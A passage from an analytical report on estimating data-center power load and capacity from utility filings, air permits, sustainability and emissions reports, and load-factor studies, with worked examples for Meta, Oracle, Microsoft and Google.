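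The plants' opening dates are also not a reliable guide to Hyperion's growth. Entergy expects to open two plants in late 2028 and the third, at an existing site in another parish, afterward. The settlement provides for temporary transmission equipment to supply Meta with power for construction and commissioning before the first two plants open.

The settlement confirms that the contract contains minimum monthly charges, a parent guarantee, credit insurance and an early termination fee, but the public term sheet gives no amounts. Entergy filed the contract to justify building the plants but did not ask the commission to approve it, and commission staff explicitly declined to express approval. The commission's decision is good evidence that the plants will go ahead, but it does not endorse the load forecast or the contract terms.

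The settlement also requires Entergy to give commission staff an annual report of the customer's usage, demand and billing. Those are the figures an analyst would most like to have, and the settlement keeps them confidential from everyone else. Two other reports might reveal something indirectly:

- Entergy had to study what would happen to the grid if the computing part of the campus's load suddenly disappeared. A public figure for that part, together with the total load, would give Hyperion's PUE.
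- Entergy must file yearly reports on power quality until the campus has run at full operation for three consecutive years without serious problems. The end of those reports would help date the start of full operation.

The commission approved the settlement 4 to 1 on August 20, 2025. The case received much more discussion than the special contracts that Martin and Peskoe reviewed, taking up almost 90 pages of the session's official transcript (Louisiana Public Service Commission, 2025). Even so, the public learned much more about Entergy's equipment than about Meta's demand.

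### A new owner and seven more plants

Laidley changed owners within months. The Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists (2026), which had both opposed the plants, objected in their *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC*. According to the motion, Laidley now belongs to Beignet Investor LLC, a joint venture owned 80 percent by the investment firm Blue Owl and 20 percent by Meta. Beignet registered in Delaware on the day of the commission's vote and has borrowed about $27 billion for the project. Meta rents the data center from Beignet and can leave every four years, starting as early as 2033.

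The opponents argue in their motion that this change weakens the protections for other customers, since the only signed guarantee comes from a company that no longer owns Laidley. They also acknowledge that Meta would have to compensate investors if it left and a sale of the data center failed to cover what they were owed. The change makes the contract's length less informative about how long Meta will use the campus. Laidley's contract runs for 15 years, with up to three five-year extensions, but Meta has not committed to staying that long. The opponents also say that Laidley had already proposed a larger load than in the original application, and that Entergy planned more transmission to serve it.

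In March 2026 Entergy announced seven more gas plants for an expansion of Meta's site. Straight Arrow News' *In race for AI data centers, regulators move to fast-track Louisiana gas* reports that the customer is another Meta subsidiary, Evest LLC, on a 20-year agreement, and puts the supply for Meta at 5.2 GW. That figure may be the capacity of the plants, since the seven, like the first three, are 754 MW each, which makes 5,278 MW. All ten plants would total 7,540 MW.

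In April 2026 the commissioners voted to give the second application a shorter review, with a decision within eight months and no judge's recommendation, according to WWNO's *Advocates cite lack of transparency, rising costs as regulators fast-track second Meta* (2026). A rule change in December 2025 also exempts such projects from testing the market for cheaper alternatives, according to WBRZ's *PSC votes 4-1 to fast-track Entergy's proposal for billions in energy investments*. Without competing bids or a judge's written findings, outsiders have fewer documents to work from.

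Opponents tried to obtain the load forecast. An independent judge recommended making information on jobs and power demand available through subpoenas, but the commission rejected that 3 to 1 in August 2026 (McEwen, 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling that would force Meta to turn over key*). The public therefore knows that Meta wants more than 5 GW but can't examine the evidence for that number.

The commission scheduled its vote on the seven plants for December 16, 2026. *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote on Entergy's Meta gas* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that two weeks earlier, groups asked a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the commission had adopted its fast-track process without telling the public. Until the commission approves the plants, an analyst should keep their 5,278 MW separate from the 2,262 MW already approved.

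Project budgets are an unreliable basis for estimating undisclosed capacity, as Entergy's two Louisiana applications show. Entergy first projected $3.2 billion for 2,262 MW, or about $1.4 million per megawatt. The second application estimates more than $16 billion for 5,278 MW, or about $3 million per megawatt. An analyst who applied the first ratio to the second budget would have estimated 11.3 GW, more than twice the true figure. The first projection has not held either. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval for seven* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that one of the approved plants is over budget.

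### Oracle in Wisconsin and Google in Nevada

Oracle is one of three companies developing the Lighthouse data center campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin. The first phase would need 1.3 GW, according to Urban Milwaukee's *WEC CEO Says Oracle Will Meet Tough Data Center Finance Rules* (2026). In 2026 Oracle announced that it would subscribe to part of the output of Point Beach, the state's only operating nuclear plant, if the state commission agrees. Ekonomim's *Oracle, Point Beach Nükleer Santrali'nden elektrik alımı için anlaşma yaptı*, a Turkish news report, gives the amount as 125 to 250 MW from 2027, about a tenth to a fifth of what the first phase would need.

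The local utility, We Energies, holds the contract with Point Beach and already buys most of the plant's output. Wisconsin Watch (2026) reports that the utility has signed a new 20-year agreement for 86 percent of the output, also subject to the commission's approval. A search of the plant's direct customers for Oracle would therefore miss the subscription. The subscription would not add any generation either. Kiefer (2026), in *We Energies strikes deal to power Oracle data center with nuclear energy*, notes that the utility promotes the arrangement as a way to save its other customers millions in fuel costs. The price of Point Beach's electricity rises by more than 7 percent a year under the current contract, and Oracle would pay part of that expense.

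Wisconsin also shows why collateral is hard to convert to megawatts. In April 2026 the state commission approved a rate for very large customers. It requires data center developers with weak credit ratings to post security for the power plants that We Energies builds to serve them. Oracle said it might need to post more than $7 billion. At $3 million per megawatt, the cost in Entergy's second application, that would pay for about 2.3 GW of gas plants, far more than the first phase needs. A developer with a high enough credit rating could have the same load without posting any security.

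In Nevada, Google and the utility NV Energy developed the Clean Transition Tariff, under which NV Energy buys power from a planned 115 MW geothermal plant and Google pays for it through its utility service. The tariff gives a narrower location for the load than a virtual PPA would, because the buyer must be an NV Energy customer. However, 115 MW is the plant's capacity, and Google may use more or less than that in Nevada. The rest of its supply there comes under other terms.

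### Power generated on site

A data center may not need a PPA or a utility contract for power from its own generators. The fuel arrives by pipeline, the electricity never passes through a utility's meter, and the project may not need approval from a state utility commission. Entergy's plants in Richland Parish feed the public grid, so they don't count as on-site generation, even though one of them is on the Hyperion site.

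Bloomberg's *Oracle Agrees to Buy Power From Bloom for AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that Oracle agreed to buy up to 2.8 GW of on-site fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it. Oracle has contracted for 1.2 GW of that, for use at its US projects in 2026 and 2027. An analyst can treat the 1.2 GW as an upper limit on the load this equipment will supply. The actual load will be lower because a site that relies on its own generators needs spare ones. The total also does not show how Oracle will divide the equipment among its sites.

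Air permits can help locate data centers. In the United States, operators generally need a permit from a state or local agency before they install large gas turbines or engines. Applications usually list each unit's rated output or maximum fuel use and any limit on running hours. The total is an upper limit because it includes spares and assumes that every unit runs as much as the permit allows. Backup diesel generators often need permits too, so these files can also help locate data centers that run on grid power. Fuel cells emit little of the pollution that the permits regulate and may leave fewer records. The applicant may be a project company or the firm that supplies the generators.

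Fuel supply gives an estimate closer to actual use. Gas turbines and engines need roughly 7 to 10 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per megawatt-hour, depending on their efficiency. If the hypothetical data center ran entirely on its own gas generators, its 24 MW average load would require about 4,000 to 5,800 million Btu a day. Interstate pipelines in the United States publish their firm transport contracts, including the customer's name and the daily quantity. A site that buys gas through a local distributor or a marketer won't be listed there by name.

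The operator's fuel use also adds to its Scope 1 emissions. Burning a million Btu of natural gas releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so generating a megawatt-hour releases about 0.37 to 0.53 tonnes. A site that reported 100,000 tonnes from gas generation in a year would have generated 189,000 to 270,000 MWh, an average load of 22 to 31 MW. But companies usually publish one Scope 1 total for the whole firm, which also includes emissions from vehicles, heating and backup diesel. If another company owns and runs the generators and sells the power to the data center, the emissions belong in that company's Scope 1 total, and the data center's operator counts the electricity under Scope 2.

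## Working out average load from sustainability and emissions reports

A firm's annual electricity total is the easiest of these records to convert to load, because it covers power the firm has already used. The conversion has four steps:

1. Find the reporting year, which may not be the calendar year.
2. Find the boundary, meaning which owned data centers, leased data centers and offices the total covers.
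3. Take the total for electricity, not the one for all energy.
4. Divide by the hours in the year, normally 8,760.

Microsoft's *Data Fact Sheet* (2026) lists total electricity use of 37,026,353 MWh for the year to June 30, 2025. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average load of 4,227 MW. The total includes offices and labs as well as data centers, and Microsoft doesn't separate them.

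Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports its data centers separately from its offices and other facilities. Its figures for calendar year 2025, attached to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report*, are 42,415,800 MWh for data centers and 1,170,800 MWh for offices and other facilities. Google's data centers therefore averaged 4,842 MW, and everything else averaged 134 MW. Microsoft's offices probably also account for a small share of its total.

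Skipping the third step would make little difference for these two companies. Microsoft's total for all energy, which includes diesel and natural gas, is only about 1 percent higher than its electricity total. The error would be much larger for a firm that ran its data centers on its own gas turbines, which burn two to three megawatt-hours of fuel for each megawatt-hour of electricity.

Purchased electricity would understate such a firm's load, because it leaves out what the firm generates. Alphabet's electricity total includes both purchased and self-generated power. Subtracting purchased electricity and on-site renewable generation from that total leaves about 86,000 MWh, an average of 10 MW, which presumably came from generators burning fuel. New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* puts on-site generation at 0.02 TWh, but that is just the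 renewable part. Both amounts are tiny, but they may grow, because Google has bought part of Intersect Power, a developer that could build it data centers next to their own power plants.

Both totals include estimates. Alphabet estimates electricity from floor area where it lacks bills or readings, and Microsoft estimates it from floor area or capacity in megawatts. Neither company publishes the share it estimated. Accountants gave both totals limited assurance, so a large error is unlikely. Outsiders can't quantify the remaining uncertainty, but it is almost certainly smaller than the uncertainty from guessing a load factor.

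### The delay before publication

Annual totals are already out of date when companies publish them. Brandt (2026) announced Google's 2025 results on June 30, 2026, in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*. An average for 2025 best describes the load in mid-2025, so it was about twelve months out of date by then.

An annual average can be well below the current load when a company is growing as fast as Google. According to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026), Google's data centers used 38.4 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If that growth continued, their load on the day Google published its 2025 total was about 38 percent above the 2025 average, or 6.7 GW instead of 4.8 GW. An analyst still using that total in mid-2027, just before the next report, would estimate about half the true load.

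The growth rate may not hold. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's electricity demand rose 37 percent in 2025, after a 27 percent rise the year before. If growth fell back to 27 percent, the data centers' load in mid-2026 would have been 6.1 GW. A reasonable estimate for that date is 6.1 to 6.7 GW, although growth could also have sped up again.

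The 37 and 38 percent figures differ because one covers the whole company and the other only its data centers. New Project Media's headline mistakenly applies a 39 percent increase in data-center electricity to the company total. The error is small here, but it would matter for a company whose offices, shops or warehouses used a large share of its power.

Microsoft's electricity use grew more slowly, by 24 percent, but its data were older. The company published them in July 2026, about eighteen months after the midpoint of its reporting year at the end of December 2024. At 24 percent a year, its load would have grown 38 percent in that time, the same gap as Google's, and would have been about 5.8 GW at publication.

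The different reporting years also distort comparisons between the companies. Without adjustment, Alphabet's average load across all its sites was about 750 MW higher than Microsoft's. Moving Microsoft's figure forward six months at its own growth rate reduces the difference to about 270 MW, so most of the apparent gap came from the different reporting years.

An analyst who calculates growth should take both years from the same edition of a report. Microsoft revises its earlier figures when it buys a company, changes a method or finds an error. For example, it has added the game publisher Activision Blizzard King to its data, so an analyst who compared an old edition with a new one could mistake that acquisition for data-center growth.

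Annual growth rates also hide how unevenly load grows. A new campus can add hundreds of megawatts within months, and a delayed grid connection can postpone them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the earnings call for the quarter to June 2026 that the company had added 31 data centers, according to S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026). None of that expansion would appear in a total that ends in June 2025. Load can also grow without any construction, so tracking only new buildings would miss some of the growth. Microsoft reports that in the year to June 2025 it freed more than 690 MW of unused power in existing data centers so that they could take on more work.

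### Microsoft's site table

The 29 locations in Microsoft's table used a total of 15,931,489 MWh, an average load of 1,819 MW. That total matches S&P Global's figure of 43 percent, which is a share of all Microsoft's electricity, including offices, rather than of its data-center electricity, which Microsoft doesn't publish.

The table is most useful for a few very large locations. After Boydton come Des Moines, Iowa, at 246 MW; San Antonio, Texas, at 164 MW; Quincy, Washington, at 158 MW; Dublin at 149 MW; and Hollands Kroon in the Netherlands at 147 MW. Together with Boydton, these account for two-thirds of the electricity in the table. (Estimating their capacity would require a load factor for each, which is a separate step.)

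Small entries need more care, because dividing by 8,760 hours assumes a site ran all year. Atlanta's 11,718 MWh comes to 1.3 MW, but the site could be a small one that ran for twelve months or a large one that opened in June. If the hypothetical data center had opened on May 1 and drawn 24 MW from the start, it would have used 35,136 MWh by June 30, and dividing by 8,760 would give a load of 4 MW. The table gives no opening dates, so an analyst would have to get them from permits, satellite images or local news.

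The other 21.1 TWh of Microsoft's electricity, an average of 2,408 MW, isn't assigned to any location. Microsoft reports by *operational control*, counting the facilities it runs whether it owns or leases them, so its leased data centers count toward the company total and its Scope 2 emissions. The unassigned remainder also includes offices, labs and some very small owned data centers, and probably the power used to test new equipment before it goes into service.

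Most of this electricity must go to leased data centers. Even if Microsoft's offices and labs used three times as much electricity as Alphabet's, they would account for about 400 MW, leaving some 2,000 MW for leased data centers. Microsoft probably uses more power in the data centers it leases than in those it owns.

The company also publishes its total electricity by region, which shows where the missing load is. In the table below, Querétaro, Mexico, counts as part of Latin America:

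| Region | All Microsoft electricity (MW) | Owned data centers in the site table (MW) | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2,386 | 1,334 | 56% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 1,139 | 404 | 36% |
| Asia | 626 | 80 | 13% |
| Latin America | 76 | 1 | 1% |
| World | 4,227 | 1,819 | 43% |

The site table covers more than half of Microsoft's electricity in North America but only about an eighth in Asia. As a map of the company's computing, it greatly understates Asia and almost omits Latin America. The regional totals do put an upper limit on leased load, which in Asia averaged no more than about 550 MW in the year to June 2025.

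### Leased sites at Google

Google rents space for some of its servers in *colocation* facilities, which are buildings run by other companies. Alphabet counts emissions from the servers' electricity in Scope 2, but it counts those from the electricity for cooling, lighting and security in Scope 3, under leased assets. Its description of purchased electricity suggests that the 42.4 TWh for data centers also leaves out this overhead.

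Adding the missing overhead would raise Google's average data-center load by only about 3 percent. Alphabet reports 555,000 tonnes of emissions for the category, including emissions from producing fuel and from losses on power lines. With those sources included, a plausible emissions rate is 400 to 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, which would put the overhead at 1.1 to 1.4 TWh, or roughly 130 to 160 MW.

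The same figure gives a rough idea of how much Google relies on colocation. Where a building's PUE is unknown, Alphabet uses the average from an industry survey, which was 1.54 in 2025. Overhead is 54 percent of the servers' own electricity use at that PUE and 30 percent at a more efficient 1.3. The servers in colocation sites would then draw between 240 and 530 MW, or 5 to 11 percent of Google's data-center total. The estimate depends on two guesses, but even its upper end is far below the share of Microsoft's load that appears to be in leased sites.

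In a third arrangement, a firm rents computing as a service from a company that owns and runs the servers. The provider normally counts the emissions from the servers' electricity under Scope 2, and the customer counts them under Scope 3 as a purchased service. An AI developer that does all its training in a cloud provider's data centers could therefore report almost no electricity of its own.

Unlike Microsoft, Google has not published a table of electricity use by site. Alphabet does list the water used in 2025 at 40 named data center locations, from 1,746 million gallons in Council Bluffs, Iowa, to about 100,000 gallons in Winschoten in the Netherlands. Water use can look like a proxy for electricity use because much of a data center's water goes to cooling.

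Microsoft's table, which covers both water and electricity, shows that water use is not a reliable guide to load. The Phoenix data centers withdrew 981 million liters of water and the Dublin data centers only 18 million, yet Dublin used more electricity. Phoenix used about 75 times as much water per megawatt-hour because of differences in climate and cooling equipment. An analyst can therefore use Google's list to find the company's data centers but not to rank them by load.

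### How the two Scope 2 methods work

Location-based accounting uses an *emission factor*, the average emissions per unit of electricity on the local grid. If the invented data center's 210,240 MWh came from a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour (0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour), its location-based emissions would be about 84,000 tonnes.

To calculate market-based emissions, a firm subtracts the electricity it has matched with PPAs, certificates and other clean-energy contracts, then applies an emission factor to the rest. In Europe that is usually a *residual* factor, which describes the grid's power after removing the clean electricity that other buyers have claimed. With its load unchanged at 24 MW, the invented data center would have market-based emissions of about 8,400 tonnes at the same 400 grams if contracts covered 90 percent of its electricity, and zero if they covered all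 of it.

Firms tend to highlight the market-based result because it shows the benefit of their purchases. Google's operational emissions, which combine Scope 1 with market-based Scope 2, fell by 2 percent in 2025. Brandt presents this as a sign that the company can grow without increasing its emissions. Google's electricity demand rose 37 percent that year, but an outsider who saw only the emissions figure might conclude that the company had used slightly less power.

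The rules for matching also vary. Alphabet says it bought enough renewable electricity to match 100 percent of what it used in 2025, but its market-based emissions were 2.8 million tonnes. For the 100 percent claim, it compares worldwide annual totals, so surplus wind power in one region can offset consumption in another. For Scope 2, it allocates renewable electricity by region, which covers 36.2 of its 43.6 TWh overall but only 15 percent of consumption in Asia Pacific.

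Google aims to match its electricity use with carbon-free power hour by hour on every grid. New Project Media describes Google as already doing this, but S&P Global puts the carbon-free share of the electricity supplying Google's data centers at 65 percent in 2025, down from 66 percent the year before, and at 13 percent in Asia Pacific.

Google, like Microsoft, has contracted for far more clean-energy capacity than its average load. By the end of 2025 it had signed agreements for nearly 35 GW, about seven times that load. Google says this could supply more than 28 million American homes, but that calculation assumes the plants run at full output all year.

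### Testing whether emissions reveal electricity use

An analyst can estimate a firm's electricity use by dividing its location-based emissions by an emission factor. Microsoft and Google are good test cases because they publish both emissions and electricity use by region, so an outsider can check the estimate against the reported figure.

Microsoft's location-based emissions for North America were 6,273,714 tonnes in the year to June 2025. A simple emission factor to use is 370 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is close to the recent US average. Dividing by it gives 17.0 TWh, or an average load of 1,936 MW. Microsoft used 20,901,408 MWh in the region, or 2,386 MW on average, so the estimate is 19 percent too low.

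The reason is that Microsoft's electricity came from cleaner grids than average. Its North American emissions work out to 300 grams per kilowatt-hour. The company applies emission factors for individual parts of the US grid, and some of its largest sites are in places with relatively clean power, such as Quincy, where hydroelectric dams supply much of the electricity.

Google's sites were closer to average. Dividing its North American emissions by the same 370 grams gives 31.5 TWh, 2 percent below the 32.2 TWh it reported. An analyst who had only the emissions could not tell that the estimate was accurate for Google but a fifth too low for Microsoft.

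Borrowing a competitor's ratio doesn't solve the problem. Dividing each firm's location-based emissions by its electricity gives these averages, in grams per kilowatt-hour:

| Region | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 300 | 363 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 254 | 175 |
| Latin America | 122 | 204 |
| Asia or Asia Pacific | 572 | 501 |
| World | 325 | 348 |

If we estimated Microsoft's electricity use in Europe, the Middle East and Africa from Google's ratio for that region, we would get 14.5 TWh, 45 percent above the true figure. For the whole world, Google's ratio would put Microsoft's total about 7 percent too low. The global estimate is closer because the regional errors partly cancel. That is partly luck, and the errors might cancel less for a company with most of its sites in one or two regions.

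An analyst should divide reported emissions by the emission factors the company used, even if newer ones describe the grid more accurately, because the aim is to recover the electricity use that the company multiplied by those factors. Like most companies, Microsoft used the latest factors available. For the year to June 2025, these described US grids in 2023 and grids in much of the rest of the world in 2022.

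Knowing where a firm's data centers are would help most, because the analyst could then weight the local factors by each site's likely size. Without the locations, a sensible minimum error for a regional estimate is about a fifth in either direction, and the European example shows that the error can be much larger.

The method estimates growth in load more reliably than the level of load. Microsoft's worldwide location-based emissions rose 21 percent in the year to June 2025, while its electricity use rose 24 percent. The small difference is consistent with grids slowly getting cleaner or the company expanding in places with cleaner grids. The difference adds up over longer periods. Between the years ending in June 2020 and June 2025, these emissions grew to 2.8 times their original level and electricity use to 3.4 times.

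Market-based emissions cannot be used to estimate load. Microsoft assigns zero emissions to renewable electricity it has bought, and its purchases covered practically all its consumption in North America. It reported 1,232 tonnes for the region, which at 370 grams per kilowatt-hour would mean 3,330 MWh, or an average load of 0.4 MW. The true load was about 6,000 times as high.

Market-based emissions also do not track growth in electricity use. When Microsoft stopped using short-term certificates, its market-based emissions in Asia rose almost ninefold, from 232,566 to 2,048,573 tonnes, while its electricity use there rose 26 percent. In North America, its electricity use also rose 26 percent, but its market-based emissions fell slightly.

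### Firms that publish emissions but no electricity total

The method is only needed for companies that don't publish their electricity use. Among the hyperscalers, that has mainly been Amazon. In its sustainability report for 2024, Amazon gave its Scope 2 emissions and said it had matched all of its electricity with renewable energy, but it didn't say how much electricity it used. Its market-based emissions would be useless for estimating that amount, for the same reason as Microsoft's.

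A location-based figure for Amazon would give a very rough estimate of the company's total electricity use, which includes warehouses, delivery stations, offices and shops as well as data centers. It is hard to separate the electricity used by these other facilities from that of the cloud business. An analyst would need to estimate it from something like floor area, which would add a second source of error. The correction could be much larger than at Google, where it is less than 3 percent.

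Other disclosures sometimes show a firm's total electricity use more directly. A firm that claims to match 100 percent of its electricity may publish how many megawatt-hours it counted toward the claim. Alphabet counted 32,986,300 MWh from purchase agreements, 24,800 from on-site generation and 10,575,500 from renewable power already on local grids. These add up exactly to its total electricity use because Alphabet counts only as much from its purchase agreements as it needs to reach 100 percent. An analyst could therefore have calculated the total from these figures even if Alphabet had not published it.

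This shortcut doesn't work for Microsoft, which also reports a 100 percent match but lists only 34.5 TWh of matched renewable electricity, 2.5 TWh less than it used. The listed figure excludes renewable power already on the grid, which Microsoft counts toward the 100 percent. Treating the 34.5 TWh as total consumption would make the load estimate about 7 percent too low. Before adding up a firm's purchases, an analyst has to check what the firm's percentage includes.

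### Voluntary and compulsory reporting

No law required Microsoft and Google to publish most of the details that make their reports useful, including Microsoft's site table, and either company could leave them out next year. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is a voluntary standard. A company that follows it must report Scope 2 emissions by both methods if it has access to contracts or certificates, but it need not publish electricity use by site. Existing laws either require companies to report better data that is kept confidential or require them to publish data that is harder to convert to load.

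The European Union collects better data under its energy efficiency directive, which requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report every year, except those that serve only defense or civil protection. The reports include the site's total energy consumption and the power rating of its computing equipment. An analyst with access to both could estimate load factors for individual data centers instead of assuming them, which would remove much of the uncertainty in this approach. The first reports were due in September 2024, and the third round in May 2026.

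Little of this information is public. The directive calls for operators to publish it, except where laws on trade secrets and confidentiality apply. But the 2024 regulation that set up the European database requires the Commission and member states to keep data for individual sites confidential, and provides for publishing only national and EU-wide aggregates. An analyst can use those aggregates to check whether estimates for several firms add up to a plausible national total, but not to find the load of a particular building. The regulation describes the reporting as the first phase of a common rating scheme for data centers, so the Commission may eventually publish more about individual sites.

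California's Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, usually called SB 253, covers listed and privately held US companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Their emissions reports become public, so the law could produce the first emissions figures from some large operators that have never published a sustainability report.

The law requires companies to report emissions, not electricity use, so an analyst would have to estimate electricity use from the location-based emissions figure, with an error like the one for Microsoft. Companies also report totals for the whole firm, not for each site. An AI developer that rents its computing would report few emissions under Scope 2. The emissions from its cloud use would appear in Scope 3, combined with those from everything else it buys.

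The state regulator, the California Air Resources Board, set August 10, 2026, as the deadline for the first reports on Scopes 1 and 2. Scope 3 reporting is due to begin in 2027. The board let companies base their first reports on data they were already collecting, so the 2026 reports will be uneven. Business groups have also challenged the law in court. A missing report is not yet good evidence that a company has little load.

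Federal disclosure is weaker. In 2024 the SEC adopted a rule that would have required many listed companies to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions that matter to investors, but it suspended the rule during legal challenges and stopped defending it in 2025. The EIA surveys utilities about their electricity sales, but it normally groups data centers with offices, shops and hospitals in the commercial sector. In 2026 it began pilot surveys of data centers in a few regions. A regular national survey would give analysts a more reliable national total, but it would probably not identify individual sites, because statistical agencies usually publish aggregates.

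The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is also revising its Scope 2 rules. Under a proposal it opened to public comment in October 2025, companies would have to match their electricity use hour by hour with clean power from a grid that could plausibly deliver it to them before counting that power in their market-based emissions. The current rules allow annual matching, which lets a company use solar power from June afternoons to offset consumption on December nights. The organization plans to publish the final standard in 2027, so companies' 2026 reports still follow the current rules.

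Hourly matching would probably raise the market-based emissions of most hyperscalers, including Google, which reports that a third of the electricity supplying its data centers isn't carbon-free, but those emissions would remain a poor guide to load. The proposal also encourages companies to use emission factors that cover smaller areas and shorter periods in location-based reporting. This would describe their emissions better, but it would make it harder for outsiders who don't know where and when a company uses power to choose the right factor and work out its total electricity use.

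## Combining the records into an estimate of a firm's capacity

Google's data centers drew an average of 4.8 GW in 2025. Dividing that by a load factor gives their facility capacity, and estimating the number of AI chips from that capacity requires assumptions about cooling and equipment. Firms rarely publish the ratios for these steps, so each step widens the range of possible answers.

### From average load to facility capacity

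The study by Guidi and colleagues is the most useful public source on load factors, although they worked in the opposite direction, from capacity to electricity use. They bought a list of 675 US hyperscale sites from Baxtel, a data provider, and matched the addresses to building outlines and aerial photographs. They kept the 403 sites whose floor area they could establish. Baxtel had capacities for 397 of these, and they estimated the other six capacities with a statistical model based on floor area, climate and grid region. In each scenario they applied one load factor to every site.

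The six estimated sites hardly affect the total, but the model's errors matter to anyone estimating capacity from a satellite image alone. When the researchers tested the model on sites left out of its training data, its estimates were off by an average of 10 to 14 MW, a quarter to a third of the average site's capacity.

Their four load factors are based on different assumptions about how operators size and use buildings. The last column below applies each one to Google's average load.

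| Load factor | Basis | Electricity, 403 sites (TWh) | Google's capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | Ordinary servers, building sized for their rated maximum power | 67.7 | 10.1 |
| 0.58 | Ordinary servers, building sized for the maximum measured in use | 81.8 | 8.3 |
| 0.663 | Average server use, applied to the whole building | 93.5 | 7.3 |
| 0.70 | Fleet with a lot of AI training | 98.6 | 6.9 |

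The 0.663 load factor comes from an earlier finding that hyperscale servers run at full power about 48.8 percent of the time and draw 34.2 percent of full power the rest of the time (0.488 + 0.512 × 0.342 = 0.663). Guidi and colleagues think it is too high for a whole building, because operators size electrical equipment for the hottest days and leave room for more servers. They kept it for comparison with older work. One of their summary tables still seems to be based on it, giving the median site's consumption as 209 gigawatt-hours a year. A site with the median capacity of 36 MW would use that much at 0.663, but only 183 gigawatt-hours at their central value of 0.58. Before reusing a published consumption figure, an analyst should find out which load factor was used to calculate it.

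The researchers checked their central value of 0.58 by combining server use with typical PUEs for different climates and a 30 percent allowance for spare capacity. The result was 0.59, with regional results from 0.54 on the Pacific coast to 0.64 in Texas. But they describe the 30 percent as illustrative. A 20 percent allowance raises the result to 0.64, and also using the servers' rated power raises it to 0.71. The check therefore supports the range better than it supports the central value.

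Guidi and colleagues also compared their totals with figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which imply that US hyperscale sites used about 120 TWh in 2024. Their 403 sites would account for 56 to 82 percent of that, depending on the load factor. The comparison supports the order of magnitude of their totals, but it can't establish the load factor because the sizes of the 272 missing sites are unknown. If those sites are as large as the others, the IEA figure implies a load factor of about 0.51. If they are half as large, it implies 0.64. The two estimates also share some assumptions. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, notes that the IEA extended a method from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and the modeling behind Guidi and colleagues' load factors also uses that laboratory's parameters.

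Google's capacity is therefore roughly 7 to 10 GW. The 3.2 GW spread equals about 80 average hyperscale sites and comes entirely from the load factor, since Google's electricity use is the same in every row. The four load factors are scenarios for a national average, so the range isn't a statistical confidence interval. A company that fills its halls unusually fast or slowly could fall outside these scenarios.

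The range is also for mid-2025. If Google's load in mid-2026 is 6.1 to 6.7 GW, as estimated earlier, its capacity would be 8.7 to 14 GW. For Microsoft, whose average load of 4.2 GW includes its offices, the same load factors give a capacity of 6.0 to 8.8 GW at the end of 2024.

### Why PPA portfolios give a much larger number

Contracted clean-power capacity is too far above data-center load to serve as even a rough measure of a firm's data-center capacity. Google has contracted for nearly 35 GW, about seven times its average load, and Microsoft for 40 GW, more than nine times its own. S&P Global puts Google's share at about a quarter of the clean-energy portfolio of the four largest US buyers, which implies that the four have contracted for roughly 140 GW together. The research firm Gartner puts the power demand of all the world's data centers at 104 GW in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

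Published figures explain most of the gap for Microsoft. Two Microsoft executives, Nakagawa and Walsh, report in *A milestone achievement in our journey to carbon negative* that 19 GW of the 40 GW was running by the end of 2025 and that the rest should start over the following five years. Undelivered projects therefore account for a factor of 2.1 in the gap.

Most of the remaining gap comes from capacity factors. Microsoft matched 34.5 TWh through its contracts in the year to June 2025, an average of 3.9 GW. That is about a fifth of the 19 GW, which accounts for a factor of 4.8. The real capacity factor was somewhat higher because some of those plants started after June. The contracts covered about 93 percent of Microsoft's electricity, which reduces the gap slightly. Multiplying the three numbers gives the ratio of more than nine.

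Microsoft has also bought power ahead of its growth. Nakagawa and Walsh write that 40 GW could power about 10 million US homes. An average American home uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, so their comparison implies an average output of 12 GW, nearly three times the company's recent load. If Microsoft's electricity use kept growing by 24 percent a year, its load would exceed that output and pass 15 GW by the end of 2030, about when the last of these plants should be running.

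The same explanation probably holds for Google, though the evidence is thinner. According to S&P Global, Google signed contracts for 12 GW in 2025 alone, and few of those plants can have produced electricity that year. Renewables, including projects with batteries, make up 83 percent of the portfolio. Some of Google's other deals are for plants that are due to start in the 2030s but may never do so, including 500 MW of small reactors and 200 MW of nuclear fusion.

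An analyst could use one company's ratio of contracted capacity to load for a rough estimate of another's consumption, such as Amazon's. In a test on Microsoft, dividing its 40 GW of contracts by Google's ratio gives a load of 5.5 GW, 31 percent above the true figure. Applying Microsoft's ratio to Google's contracts gives a load 24 percent too low. Those errors are tolerable for a first guess, but they come from only two companies with similar goals, and one large framework agreement can change the ratio abruptly.

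Contract portfolios are even worse at showing where the load is. In the year to February 2024, S&P counted 4,013 MW from 24 projects that technology companies had contracted for US data centers to use "in part or entirely" (Good 2024). Texas had 43 percent of that capacity and California 26 percent. In Guidi and colleagues' central scenario, Texas had about 6 percent of the sites' electricity use, California's main grid less than 1 percent, and Virginia a quarter. The locations differ because developers build solar farms where land is cheap and sunshine is plentiful, and hyperscalers buy from them there.

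### Estimates from buildings and equipment

Other analysts avoid the load factor by estimating capacity from the equipment at each site. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, does this for large AI data centers, using satellite images, permits and company statements. The calculation in its *Methodology* starts with cooling, because nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat. Analysts count the cooling units outside a building and estimate the cooling capacity of each from its type, size and fans. They then divide the total by a factor that accounts for heat from other equipment to get *IT power*, the most power the computing equipment can draw.

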